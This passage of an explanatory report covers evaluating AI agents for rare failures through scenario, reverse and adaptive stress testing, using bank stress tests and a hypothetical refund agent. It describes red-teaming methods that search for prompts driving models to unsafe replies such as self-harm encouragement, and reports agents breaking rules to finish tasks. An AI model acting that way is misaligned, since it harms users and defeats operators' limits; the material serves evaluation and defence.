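Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line method on 11 open models, using real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model did worst, the actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

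These tests used 44 prompts to fit the line, fewer than half as many as the smallest test in the original study. But more data didn't simply fix the problem in a related experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, where the average forecast of a similar offensive-word score was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the tail flattens as scores approach an upper limit, though their checks were inconclusive. An evaluator can't correct the error with a fixed safety margin, because its direction changes.

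A forecast can be inaccurate even when the tail is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting the line to ten points in the usual way makes forecasts too high on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the riskiest query in only 34% of cases.

The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the mildest kind of attack and used it to forecast stronger kinds, the squared error rose 4.5-fold. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still have very different extremes. Reweighting can't correct for an attack that nobody has tried. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and leave this to later work.

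### A failure with a separate cause

Suppose the retailer once bought another shop and imported its order records. One query in 20,000 concerns an imported order. For these orders, a fault makes the lookup tool return the customer's whole order history, and in half of these cases the agent refunds every order in it.

There is a 95% chance that the 1,000 test queries include no imported order. In that case, the ten highest scores can fit the line closely, and the line forecasts a failure probability of 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. In actual use, about five of those queries will concern imported orders, each with a failure probability of 1 in 2, so the forecast is about 1,200 times too low. The line also forecasts about 0.003 failures in total, while the imported orders alone should cause about 2.5.

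Schwarzer and Niekum give a formula for the chance of such a surprise. If a share ε of queries has the separate cause, the chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among N later ones is approximately

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

For the retailer this is 94%. Even with 10,000 test queries, the chance of missing the imported orders would be 61%. The retailer would need about 60,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one such order. Fitting a more flexible curve would not help, because the ordinary queries contain no information about the fault in the lookup tool.

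Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its extreme failures become easier to forecast. They built a game in which a model must keep a password secret, and the test set usually lacks a rare kind of attack. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. But the training data included examples of the rare attack, so this doesn't show that the method works for causes of failure the developer doesn't know about.

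If the retailer knows the imported orders exist, it doesn't need to extrapolate. It can run 100 test conversations about them with a refund tool that only records requests, and should see about 50 failures.

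## Scenario analysis: testing behaviour under chosen bad conditions

The retailer can test its agent on imported orders because it already knows those orders cause trouble. Scenario analysis does the same for conditions that have not occurred yet but that somebody can describe, such as a product recall. The evaluator creates these conditions in a test and measures what the agent does, without first estimating how likely the conditions are.

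### From a recession to a bank's losses

Bank supervisors want a scenario that is severe but plausible. Every bank would survive a mild recession, and a bank that had to survive any imaginable disaster could hardly lend. US rules therefore fix part of the scenario in advance. Barr (2023) said in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, a speech he gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, that the main scenario must include a rapid rise in unemployment to at least 10% and steep falls in house prices.

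The 10% floor deliberately makes the scenario harsher when the economy is doing well. Unemployment has to rise by six percentage points if it starts at 4%, but by only three if it starts at 7%. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) points out that borrowers look safe in good times, so a model could badly underestimate how many will default when the economy worsens. In the Federal Register (2025), the Fed lists severity, credibility and procyclicality as principles of scenario design. Procyclicality is the tendency of banks and their rules to encourage lending in booms and restrict it in recessions.

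The supervisor then sets a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other figures. The Systemic Risk Centre recommends that the path cover three years in quarterly steps, which is long enough for slow losses to appear but not so long that the models' forecasts become too poor.

Next, models estimate each bank's losses along the path. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of mortgages and $8 billion of capital. The supervisor's model estimates that 10% of the mortgages would default in the scenario and that the bank would lose 45% of the money owed on them, or $4.5 billion. The bank would earn $2 billion over the same period, so its capital would fall to $5.5 billion. If the minimum is $5 billion, the bank passes the test. If house prices fell further and the bank lost 60% of the money owed on the defaulted mortgages, its capital would fall to $4 billion and it would fail the test.

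### Choosing the conditions for an AI system

Financial stress tests can start from variables such as the unemployment rate, but an evaluator of an AI system has no equivalent. The conditions that matter include who uses the system, what they ask for, what its tools return and how many staff are available to help. The evaluator has to choose a few to change, preferably ones that have a reason to change together.

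Suppose a recall, a database failure and a wave of fraud each have a 1% chance in a given week. If they were independent, all three would happen in the same week only once in a million weeks, and a manager could fairly call the scenario implausible. But a recall brings heavy traffic, which may overload the database, and free refunds attract fraudsters. If a recall makes a database failure 20% likely, and the two together make a wave of fraud 50% likely, all three will happen in about one week in 1,000, or once in 19 years.

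The evaluator can set the severity of conditions like traffic by taking the worst week on record and going somewhat beyond it. Past attacks are a poorer guide, because attackers choose what to do next. Nagaraj and Lee suggest judging an attack by the burden on the attacker, including effort, skill and the risk of being caught, rather than by how often it has happened. By that standard, a fraudulent message that anyone can copy from a forum belongs in the scenario even if nobody has used it yet.

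A scenario can also be severe without any single extreme condition. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, moderately worsening every factor at once raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each limit they had set. Doubling the frequency of attacks alone broke only some of the limits.

Before running the test, the evaluator writes down what to measure and what counts as a pass. The system then runs in a copy of its normal environment, with the same instructions and tools, except for the scenario's faults. The evaluator should measure the consequences for customers and staff as well as the system's replies.

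### A recall, a broken database and a wave of fraud

The scenario begins on a Friday morning, when the retailer recalls an $80 kettle that can overheat. Anyone who bought one can get a full refund, even after the usual 30-day deadline, but the recall doesn't cover similar kettles. Over three days the agent handles 60,000 conversations, three times the usual number. Of these, 36,000 are refund requests, spread evenly over the three days.

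On Saturday the agent's policy search fails under the load. Half the searches return an error, and the other half return an old copy of the policy that doesn't mention the recall. Throughout the weekend, 5% of refund requests come from fraudsters who never bought the kettle and share a persuasive message online.

Each of these conditions is somewhat worse than anything in the retailer's records. The worst recall doubled traffic, the longest database failure lasted seven hours, and fraudsters have never made more than 2% of refund requests.

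The retailer sets three limits in advance:

- forbidden refunds of no more than $50,000 over the weekend
- wrongful refusals to no more than 2% of the customers entitled to a refund
- no more than 5,000 conversations a day handed over to staff

The limit on refusals is necessary because an agent that turned everybody away would never pay a forbidden refund.

The retailer doesn't have to simulate all 60,000 conversations. It can have simulated customers hold a few hundred or a few thousand test conversations for each combination of customer and database fault, and then multiply each failure rate by the number of such requests in the scenario. Suppose the results are these:

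| Refund requests | Number in scenario | Forbidden refunds in test | Expected forbidden refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, search working | 22,800 | 0.1% | 23 |
| Honest customer, search failing | 11,400 | 1% | 114 |
| Fraudster, search working | 1,200 | 5% | 60 |
| Fraudster, search failing | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Total | 36,000 | 1.2% | 437 |

At $80 each, the forbidden refunds cost about $35,000, which is within the limit. More than half of them come from fraudsters who reach the agent while the search is failing, although such cases make up less than 2% of the requests.

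Testing the two problems separately would have underestimated the number of forbidden refunds. With the search working and no fraud, the retailer would expect 36. A failing search alone would raise this to 144, and fraud alone to 124. Adding the two increases to the original 36 gives 232, just over half the 437 in the combined scenario.

The tests can be fairly small because failures are common in these conditions. With 200 test conversations, the retailer can estimate a failure rate of 40% to within about seven percentage points. A backtest of the ordinary rate needed 200,000 conversations.

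The agent does much worse on refusals. Suppose 30,000 of the honest customers are entitled to a refund, 10,000 on each day. On Saturday, half of that day's customers contact the agent while it is reading the old policy, and it refuses 60% of them because they have missed its deadline. That is 3,000 people, or 10% of everyone entitled to a refund, which is five times the limit.

If the agent passed every refund request to staff when the search failed or returned an outdated policy, staff would receive 12,000 conversations on Saturday, more than twice the limit. Putting the recall notice directly into the agent's instructions might work better, because the agent would no longer need to search for it.

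After such a repair, the retailer should vary the details before testing again, because the agent may only have learned to handle kettles. Banks have exploited predictable scenarios in a similar way. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. In a real downturn, renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive.

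If a recall does happen, the retailer can put the actual numbers of customers and fraudsters into the table and check whether the measured failure rates predict the actual number of failures. A large difference would mean that the test misjudged the agent's behaviour, not merely that the weekend was worse than the scenario.

### Probability, severity and reach

The kettle refunds are all the same size, but many other failures are not. The harm formula of Nagaraj and Lee multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, which they call the blast radius. They calculate the probability from the number of actions the agent takes:

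probability of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Here h is the chance that any single action is harmful and T is the number of actions in a task. If h is 0.1%, the probability of at least one harmful action is 4.9% over 50 actions and 9.5% over 100. The probability grows slightly less than proportionally because some of the extra harmful actions occur in tasks that already contained one. Over 1,000 actions, it is 63%.

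This calculation assumes that actions are independent and equally risky. An agent that believes a false story early in a task may act on it several times. For the same average number of harmful actions, fewer tasks would then go wrong, but each would contain more harmful actions.

Severity depends on how much of the damage somebody can undo:

severity = size of the harm × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of repairing it once detected)

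If staff notice half of the wrong refunds in time and can reverse 40% of those, they recover 20% of the money. A wrong refund of $80 then costs the retailer $64 on average. A leak of customer data can almost never be repaired, and some harms of this kind are beyond what any financial reserve can cover.

Reach is the number of orders, accounts or systems that a harmful action can affect. The evaluator should count what the agent could affect under attack, not only what it affects in ordinary use. A refund tool may normally handle one order at a time but have permission to open every order in the database. Banks similarly count part of a customer's unused credit line as money at risk, because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it.

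### When everything gets worse at once

Multiplying separate averages of the three factors can give an answer that is far too low if the same event makes all three worse. For example, an attacker who gets an agent to act harmfully may also hide the evidence and use permissions that the agent rarely needs.

Suppose 97% of an agent's episodes, or complete tasks, are normal and attackers interfere with the other 3%. Severity and reach are in arbitrary units:

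| | Normal episodes (97%) | Attacked episodes (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.00997 |
| Severity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.218 |
| Reach | 100 | 1,000 | 127 |
| Product of the three | 0.02 | 240 | 0.28 |

Multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of about 0.28. The correct method is to multiply within each kind of episode first and then average the products:

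0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 240 ≈ 7.2

The true figure is 26 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the attacked episodes. Banks call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a trading partner tends to owe them more when it becomes less able to pay.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes of 12 actions each and found a smaller but still large gap. In 3% of episodes, an attack raised the chance that each action would be financially harmful from 0.4% to 18%. It also cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25% and multiplied the reach by 2.5. The true average loss was $1,775 per episode, compared with $838 from multiplying the averages. Attacked episodes made up 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. These numbers are illustrative, like the others in the paper.

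The share of attacked episodes is probably the least certain number in such a calculation. If it rose from 3% to 6%, the expected harm in the table would double to about 14.4. The expected harm per attacked episode would still be 240, and a scenario test can estimate that figure even if no one knows how often attacks will happen.

### Many agents on one model

A regulator or an insurer can make a similar mistake when adding up the risks of many agents. Suppose 100 shops each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If the agents fail independently, about one shop has a failure in an average week, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same week is about 1 in 13 million. If instead all 100 shops rent the same language model, and every serious failure comes from a weakness in that model, the average is still one failure a week, but most weeks have none, and about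 once every two years all 100 shops fail together.

Real shops would fall in between, because their tools, policies and customers differ. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, a single agent needs protection against a loss of $2,245 at the 99% level. With 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 per agent, because good results in some offset bad results in others. With 256 agents on one model, it falls only to $782, and adding more agents would not bring it close to $153.

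Using several different models would help, but perhaps not enough. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents increasingly read and act on each other's output. If agents rely on each other more under pressure, they can fail together even when they run on different models.

Financial markets offer some indirect evidence. Meng and Chen studied the holdings of 10,957 US investment managers from 2013 to 2024. In periods of stress, differences in returns grew by 41% among investors who relied on human judgement, but by a statistically insignificant 8% among those they classified as AI-driven. This fits their theory that AI-driven investors make the same mistakes in good and bad times. They acknowledge that quarterly data and the small number of crises make this a weak test.

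A single shop can't test what would happen if a faulty update reached all of a developer's customers on the same afternoon, because it can't see how the other agents would react or whether all the shops would be calling the same support line. The developer or a regulator has to organise such a test.

### AI scenarios in UK financial regulation

UK financial regulators have begun to plan tests of this broader kind. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial policy, criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for not running AI-specific stress tests. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the committee recommended that both do so. Witnesses had warned the committee about cyberattacks, reliance on a few foreign AI and cloud companies, and trading systems that might all follow the same signals.

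Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejecting the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Breeden wrote that the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

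The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and find out when they would start herding, meaning they would all buy or sell together and make a market shock worse. The work may also explore whether changing the agents' objectives would prevent this. This is the closest of the Bank's plans to a test of AI behaviour.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, though officials had not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

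By November the Bank of England had grown more concerned. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents in which people had trouble controlling single agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered what might happen to markets if many agents responded to similar information.

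The Bank's planned 2027 scenario is part of its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. It will examine how firms and the wider financial sector would respond to disruption related to advanced AI and restore services such as payments. Business Quarter reports that 88% of financial firms that answered a survey by the two regulators expected advanced AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate if several AI incidents happened at once.

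### Two bank scenarios that missed the danger

A scenario test can give false reassurance if it is designed for a different crisis from the one that comes. A clear example is the test that a US agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from 2002. The two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans by mid-2008. In 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had almost no risk of insolvency. Both companies held far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the rescue cost $187.5 billion.

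Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the stress-test scenario was too mild. It copied house prices in a group of southern states from 1984 to 1993, which fell 11% from their peak, whereas prices fell 18% nationally in the real crisis. The scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are at growing risk of default.

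The model that turned the scenario into losses was also faulty. The agency had estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed how they chose borrowers. Actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The law required the agency to publish the whole model, which may have discouraged it from making changes.

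Frame and colleagues calculated what better versions of the test would have found. The original model still showed enough capital in the second quarter of 2008, just before the rescue. A regularly updated model that included borrowers' credit scores and loan documentation would have shown a shortage a year earlier. If the scenario had also matched the actual fall in house prices, the shortage would have been visible at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

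They caution that a test isn't bad just because its scenario was milder than the later crisis, since preparing for every possible disaster could cost more than it is worth. Failing to update the model is harder to defend. The retailer would make the same mistake if it kept testing new agents with simulated fraudsters based on three-year-old chats.

The test also covered only mortgages that the companies already held, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. Similarly, a scenario test of an agent with four tools provides little evidence about how the same agent will behave after it gets a fifth.

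Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a less clear-cut case. The bank held many bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year loses about 20% of its value if the rate on new bonds rises to 4%. Axios' *Fed says nation's largest banks can withstand severe economic shock* (2023) notes that the Fed's annual tests had rarely included such a rise. CU Times (2023) reports that nearly all the scenarios except those of 2013 and 2015 were recessions in which inflation and short-term rates fell.

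The stress-test rules required a jump in unemployment and a fall in house prices. As Barr explained after Silicon Valley Bank failed, these usually go with low inflation and falling interest rates. In such a scenario, the bank's bonds would have gained value.

The Fed had never put Silicon Valley Bank through its annual stress test, and the bank was not due for one until 2024, according to Roll Call (2023). It had grown so quickly that most of the rules for large banks did not yet apply to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains. The Fed's own review found that the test would have come sooner if regulators had not loosened the rules in 2018 and 2019.

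Senator John Kennedy argued at a hearing that including the bank in the 2022 test would have made no difference, because that test covered falling output, unemployment and losses on commercial property. He was probably right about the bond losses. To catch the problem, the Fed would have needed both to test the bank earlier and to use a suitable scenario. Similarly, a retailer that tests only its busiest agents once a year could miss one that grows from 1,000 to 100,000 conversations a month between tests.

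After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Feldberg (2024) told Congress that stress tests should use several scenarios because crises tend to start in unexpected places. Barr had made the same case and announced extra exploratory scenarios that would not affect banks' capital requirements, which leaves supervisors freer to try unusual conditions. Even a well-chosen scenario can easily miss important losses. In an early attempt, the Fed tested a market shock with higher inflation, and large banks generally lost less than in the main test. But the shock covered only their trading and their exposure to trading partners, and left out unrealised losses from rising interest rates, the kind that had built up at Silicon Valley Bank.

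## Reverse stress testing: starting from the failure and working back

A reverse stress test doesn't depend on someone picking the right scenario first. If Silicon Valley Bank had started from its own insolvency and asked what could cause it, it would probably have identified rising interest rates fairly quickly, since it owned so many bonds.

Under the Basel Committee's 2009 definition, the starting outcome can also be a shortage of cash or a breach of the minimum capital ratio.

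### How 110 banks worked back from a loss

The largest recent exercise of this kind is ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The European Central Bank's supervisors gave 110 banks the same outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in the ratio of their best-quality capital to their risk-weighted assets. A bank with a ratio of 15% had to work out what would reduce it to 12% or lower. The supervisors chose three points because, in the past 15 to 20 years, EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year typically lost about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

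Each bank then designed a geopolitical scenario that would cause such a fall. It modelled how the scenario would affect its loans, interest income and trading, and described what its managers would do in response. Banks could not assume any new government support.

The banks came up with very different scenarios, including wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A single scenario set by the supervisor would have left out most of these.

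Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the three points. ECB Banking Supervision points out that needing an implausibly severe scenario can mean either that the bank is safe or that its model reacts too weakly to bad conditions. If a retailer's simulated agent fails only with absurd customers, the retailer should likewise consider that its simulation may be at fault.

The exercise also exposed weak plans for coping with a crisis. Of the banks, 59% would cut or suspend dividends, 40% would sell portfolios or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. These plans may work less well when many banks try them at once. Similarly, a retailer that plans to switch off its agent and hire temporary staff should check whether it could find them in the week after Christmas.

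### The most plausible way to lose a given amount

The supervisors asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the likeliest. The mathematical version asks for the likeliest. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, set it up as a search for the most probable scenario that pushes a bank's capital ratio below a threshold. In terms of losses, the problem is:

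choose s to maximise f(s), subject to loss(s) ≥ L

Here s is a set of conditions, f(s) measures how plausible they are, and L is the unacceptable loss. Without f(s), the search could return a 90% fall in house prices, which would ruin any mortgage lender but is little help in planning. With f(s), the search usually returns conditions that cause a loss of exactly L, because conditions that cause a larger loss tend to be less plausible.

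If the conditions follow a joint normal distribution, the most plausible scenario is the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from normal conditions. This distance measures how unusual a combination is, allowing for the tendency of some conditions to occur together. For two conditions, u and h, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the squared distance is

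d² = (u² + h² − 2ρuh) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a bank loses $2 billion for each standard deviation by which unemployment rises and $1 billion for each standard deviation by which house prices fall. The correlation between the two is 0.5, and a loss of $7 billion would ruin the bank. Many combinations cause exactly that loss:

| Rise in unemployment | Fall in house prices | d² | Plausibility compared with the first row |
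|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 16.3 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 | 5 | 28 | 1 in 36,000 |

The first row is the solution. A manager who looked only at unemployment would find the second scenario and think ruin much less plausible than it is.

Hurlin and colleagues turn the distance into a plausibility score, the chance of a joint shock at least as extreme as the one found. With two conditions, this is e^(−d²/2), or 3% for the first row. The chance of losing $7 billion is lower, about 0.4% here, because most equally extreme shocks would hurt this bank less or even help it.

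Two quite different scenarios can be almost equally plausible, and a bank that prepares only for the more plausible one may overlook the other. Hurlin and colleagues therefore also collect every ruinous scenario whose plausibility is within a chosen factor of that of the most plausible one.

When the link between conditions and losses is too complicated for a formula, a bank can simulate instead. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, generate many possible futures from a model of the euro-area economy and around 90 of its banks, then pick out those in which the banks do badly enough. They also review other measures of plausibility, such as a scenario's distance from a reference distribution. These methods likewise require knowing the distribution of risks in advance.

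### Plausibility without a known distribution

A bank can estimate the joint distribution of unemployment and house prices from decades of data. Nobody has such a distribution for everything a customer might type to an AI system, or for what a fraudster will try next month, so an evaluator has to use a substitute for f(s).

The retailer's records show how often the order lookup times out, how many refund requests arrive in an hour and how many customers own an expensive phone. From these records, the retailer can estimate the chance of each condition. It can also estimate the chance of conditions occurring together, but only for combinations that have occurred often enough to measure.

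For text, an evaluator can use the probability that a language model assigns to a message or reply. Ordinary sentences generally score higher than random characters, so this at least removes nonsense. But it measures how predictable the wording is, not how often customers send it.

A third substitute is a written standard of realism. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) applies one to agents that operate a computer. The paper describes a program that starts from a harmless task, proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during it, and slightly changes the instruction to make that harm more likely. The program then scores the changed instruction on whether a real user might write it, whether it still has a safe interpretation, and whether it avoids asking for the harm directly. Such a standard can rule out absurd instructions, but it can't show which of two realistic ones is more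 likely.

### The most the refund agent could lose

Suppose the retailer decides that it cannot accept losing $100,000 in forbidden refunds before a person looks at them. The agent can refund at most $500 at a time and 100 customers an hour, and staff review its refunds every four hours. The most it could pay out between reviews is

ceiling = cap per refund × refunds per hour × hours between reviews

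This comes to $500 × 100 × 4, or $200,000. The unacceptable outcome could therefore happen in as little as two hours.

The retailer can now work back to the conditions that would cause this outcome. Even if every forbidden refund were at the $500 cap, the agent would have to pay 200 of them in four hours. In an ordinary month it receives about 14 refund requests an hour, or 56 between reviews. If all 56 were forbidden and the agent paid each at the cap, the loss would be $28,000. Refunds on an $80 kettle could not cause the outcome either, because 400 of them would come to only $32,000.

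So the retailer is looking for something that brings in many more requests than usual, for expensive goods. For example, a bargain-hunting forum might publicise a wording that gets the agent to refund a $500 phone after the deadline. The retailer can use its sales records to check how large the loss could be. If only 150 customers have bought the phone, and each can get one refund, the loss can't exceed $75,000. If 5,000 have bought it, the retailer should run that weekend as a scenario test.

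The retailer can instead lower the cap to $200. The ceiling then falls to $200 × 100 × 4, or $80,000, and no combination of customers and faults can cause a loss of $100,000 between reviews.

This result doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to misbehave. It would be the same if every refund were forbidden, or if the developer replaced the model with a much worse one. The retailer only needs to know that the limits hold. This makes the calculation especially useful for irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against such harm.

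The limits must therefore sit in the payment system, where the agent can't change them. An instruction telling the agent not to refund more than $200 is not a limit in this sense, because following it depends on the behaviour under test. The retailer should then apply the same reverse test to the limits and ask what would make the lower cap fail:

| Condition, with a $200 cap | Largest possible loss before review | Time to reach $100,000 |
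|---|---|---|
| Limits work as planned | $80,000 | not reached |
| Review one hour late | $100,000 | 5 hours |
| Two copies of the agent, each allowed 100 refunds an hour | $160,000 | 2.5 hours |
| System counts a refund of 20 orders as one refund | $1.6 million | 15 minutes |

The last row could come from the fault with imported orders, where the agent refunds a customer's whole order history. If the cap applied to each order and the hourly limit counted only requests, one request could pay out $4,000, and 25 such requests would pay out $100,000. An engineer can easily test all these conditions without the language model. For example, they can submit a $201 refund, or a 101st refund within the hour, to a copy of the payment system and check that it is rejected.

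Even a review that starts on time protects the retailer only if staff notice the forbidden refunds and can stop the agent. If they miss a fraud in one review, the possible loss doubles to $160,000.

The tighter limits also have drawbacks. Staff have to handle refunds above $200. In January, when refund requests make up 40% of conversations, about 111 requests arrive in an average hour, more than the agent may pay. During the kettle recall, it could pay at most 7,200 refunds in three days, although 30,000 customers are entitled to one. The retailer could allow 400 refunds an hour for such a weekend and keep the $80,000 ceiling, but only if staff reviewed the refunds every hour.

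### Searching for the likeliest failure

The retailer could work back by hand because a refund is a sum of money and three numbers limit the total. In many systems, failure follows a long sequence of events, and there are too many possible sequences to list. Engineers working on aircraft collision avoidance developed adaptive stress testing to search them automatically.

The method needs a simulator of the system and its surroundings. A search program chooses disturbances at each step, such as a pilot's turn or climb, and sees what happens. It uses a learning algorithm to improve its choices over many simulated runs, guided by a score:

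score = sum of ln(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a failure, or − distance from failure if there was none

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest score. A route that needs three events with a chance of 1 in 10 each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A route with one event of 1 in 100 and two of 1 in 2 has a probability of 1 in 400, so it scores higher even though it includes the rarest single event. The distance term helps the program before it has found a failure, because two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart are a better starting point than two that pass a mile apart.

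In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, they took starting positions and pilots' manoeuvres from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace.

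The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found no failures. The 18% is not a collision rate, because the researchers started the aircraft in positions likely to bring them close together, and the program then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find.

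In some three-aircraft failures, the system gave all the aircraft the same instruction, so they never separated vertically. The developers already knew of this rare flaw and were working on it. Other failures happened only when a pilot swerved suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought such manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive. Plausibility scores can therefore be wrong even when they are based on a large body of radar data.

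Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for routes on which one system failed and another did not. They found 28 on which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, was safe. Searching in reverse, they found 39 on which TCAS failed but ACAS X was safe. A retailer replacing its model could similarly look for conversations in which the new model pays a forbidden refund and the old one doesn't. An average failure rate would not reveal these conversations, because a new model can be better overall and still have a weakness its predecessor lacked.

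### Searching for realistic failures in language models

*ASTPrompter* (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models. Its program searches for text that leads a model to write something unsafe, favouring text that is likely to occur. A search that ignores likelihood often produces strings of characters that no customer would type. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write readable prompts that lead another model to a chosen behaviour. These prompts produced false statements at a rate of 85%.

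*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) shows how much difference a directed search can make. It starts from BLOOM, an auditing program that needs only a short description of a behaviour. One language model invents situations in which the behaviour might appear and plays the user for three turns. The same model then grades each conversation from 0 to 10, giving a lower grade if the simulated user simply asked for the behaviour.

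Skapars and Manino made this search adaptive. Their version revises the simulated user's approach based on which earlier conversations scored highest. It also favours replies that show the behaviour, as long as the tested model could plausibly write them. They tested four small open models on eight behaviours, including dangerous medical advice and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins for no reason. They used 100 situations for each combination of model and behaviour.

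The adaptive version scored higher than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations. In tests for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary BLOOM averaged 51% of the maximum grade when it kept the worst of eight attempts, while the adaptive version averaged 100% in the same computing time. Skapars and Manino found that ordinary BLOOM could eventually reach the same level, but only with many more samples. These percentages are not shares of conversations, and they don't show how often an ordinary user would get such a reply.

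Most of the gain came from the search over replies. Revising only the simulated user's approach raised the average grade to 66%, while steering only the replies raised it to 99.5%. The study is therefore better evidence of what a model might answer than of which customers' messages are dangerous. Developers can still use the examples to find the cause of a failure or to train a monitor, which they can't do with an estimated rate alone.

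The choice of conditions to search also matters. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break a rule when doing so helped them finish a realistic task and the instructions did little to encourage it. Violations were rare and concentrated in particular settings. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or necessary for success, increased violations more than raising the stakes or threatening the agent's existence did. The retailer may learn more by removing a permitted way to solve a customer's problem than by scripting angrier customers. For instance, if the handover to staff stops working, the agent may only be able to close the conversation by giving a forbidden refund.

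### Objections to working backwards

Somebody has to name the failure before the search can begin. A program looking for forbidden refunds may never report that the agent reads out other customers' addresses. The retailer can reduce this problem by naming a consequence instead of a cause. "A loss of $100,000" covers frauds, software faults and misunderstandings that nobody has thought of, but it leaves out harms that cost no money. An open-ended audit, such as one run with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, can look for those harms. OpenAI's automated audit found calculator hacking without being given a description of it.

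Plausibility is also much harder to score for text than for house prices. In the Qwen experiment, the typical probability of each word fragment in ordinary BLOOM's replies was 27.5%. Even an unremarkable reply of 100 such fragments has a probability of about 1 in 10^56, because the same advice can be worded in so many ways. Researchers therefore average over the fragments, but the average can be high even when a reply starts with a very unlikely phrase, if that phrase makes the rest easy to predict. For this reason, Skapars and Manino also report the least likely fragment. Their scores apply only to the tested model's replies, so they don't establish that a real user would write the preceding messages.

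The retailer mainly needs to decide which failures to fix first, and it can do that without exact probabilities. Staff who handle real chats can read the search program's conversations mixed with genuine ones and mark those that look invented. If they can't tell a conversation that led to a failure from the genuine ones, that failure deserves attention, whatever its score. This check works less well for new kinds of fraud, which look strange to staff who haven't yet seen a customer try them. An easy repair, such as a lower cap, may be worth making even if the conversation seems far-fetched.

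A search that finds no failure is the weakest result. When Lee and colleagues' program found no near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. More computing time helps but never settles the question for a system with so many possible inputs.

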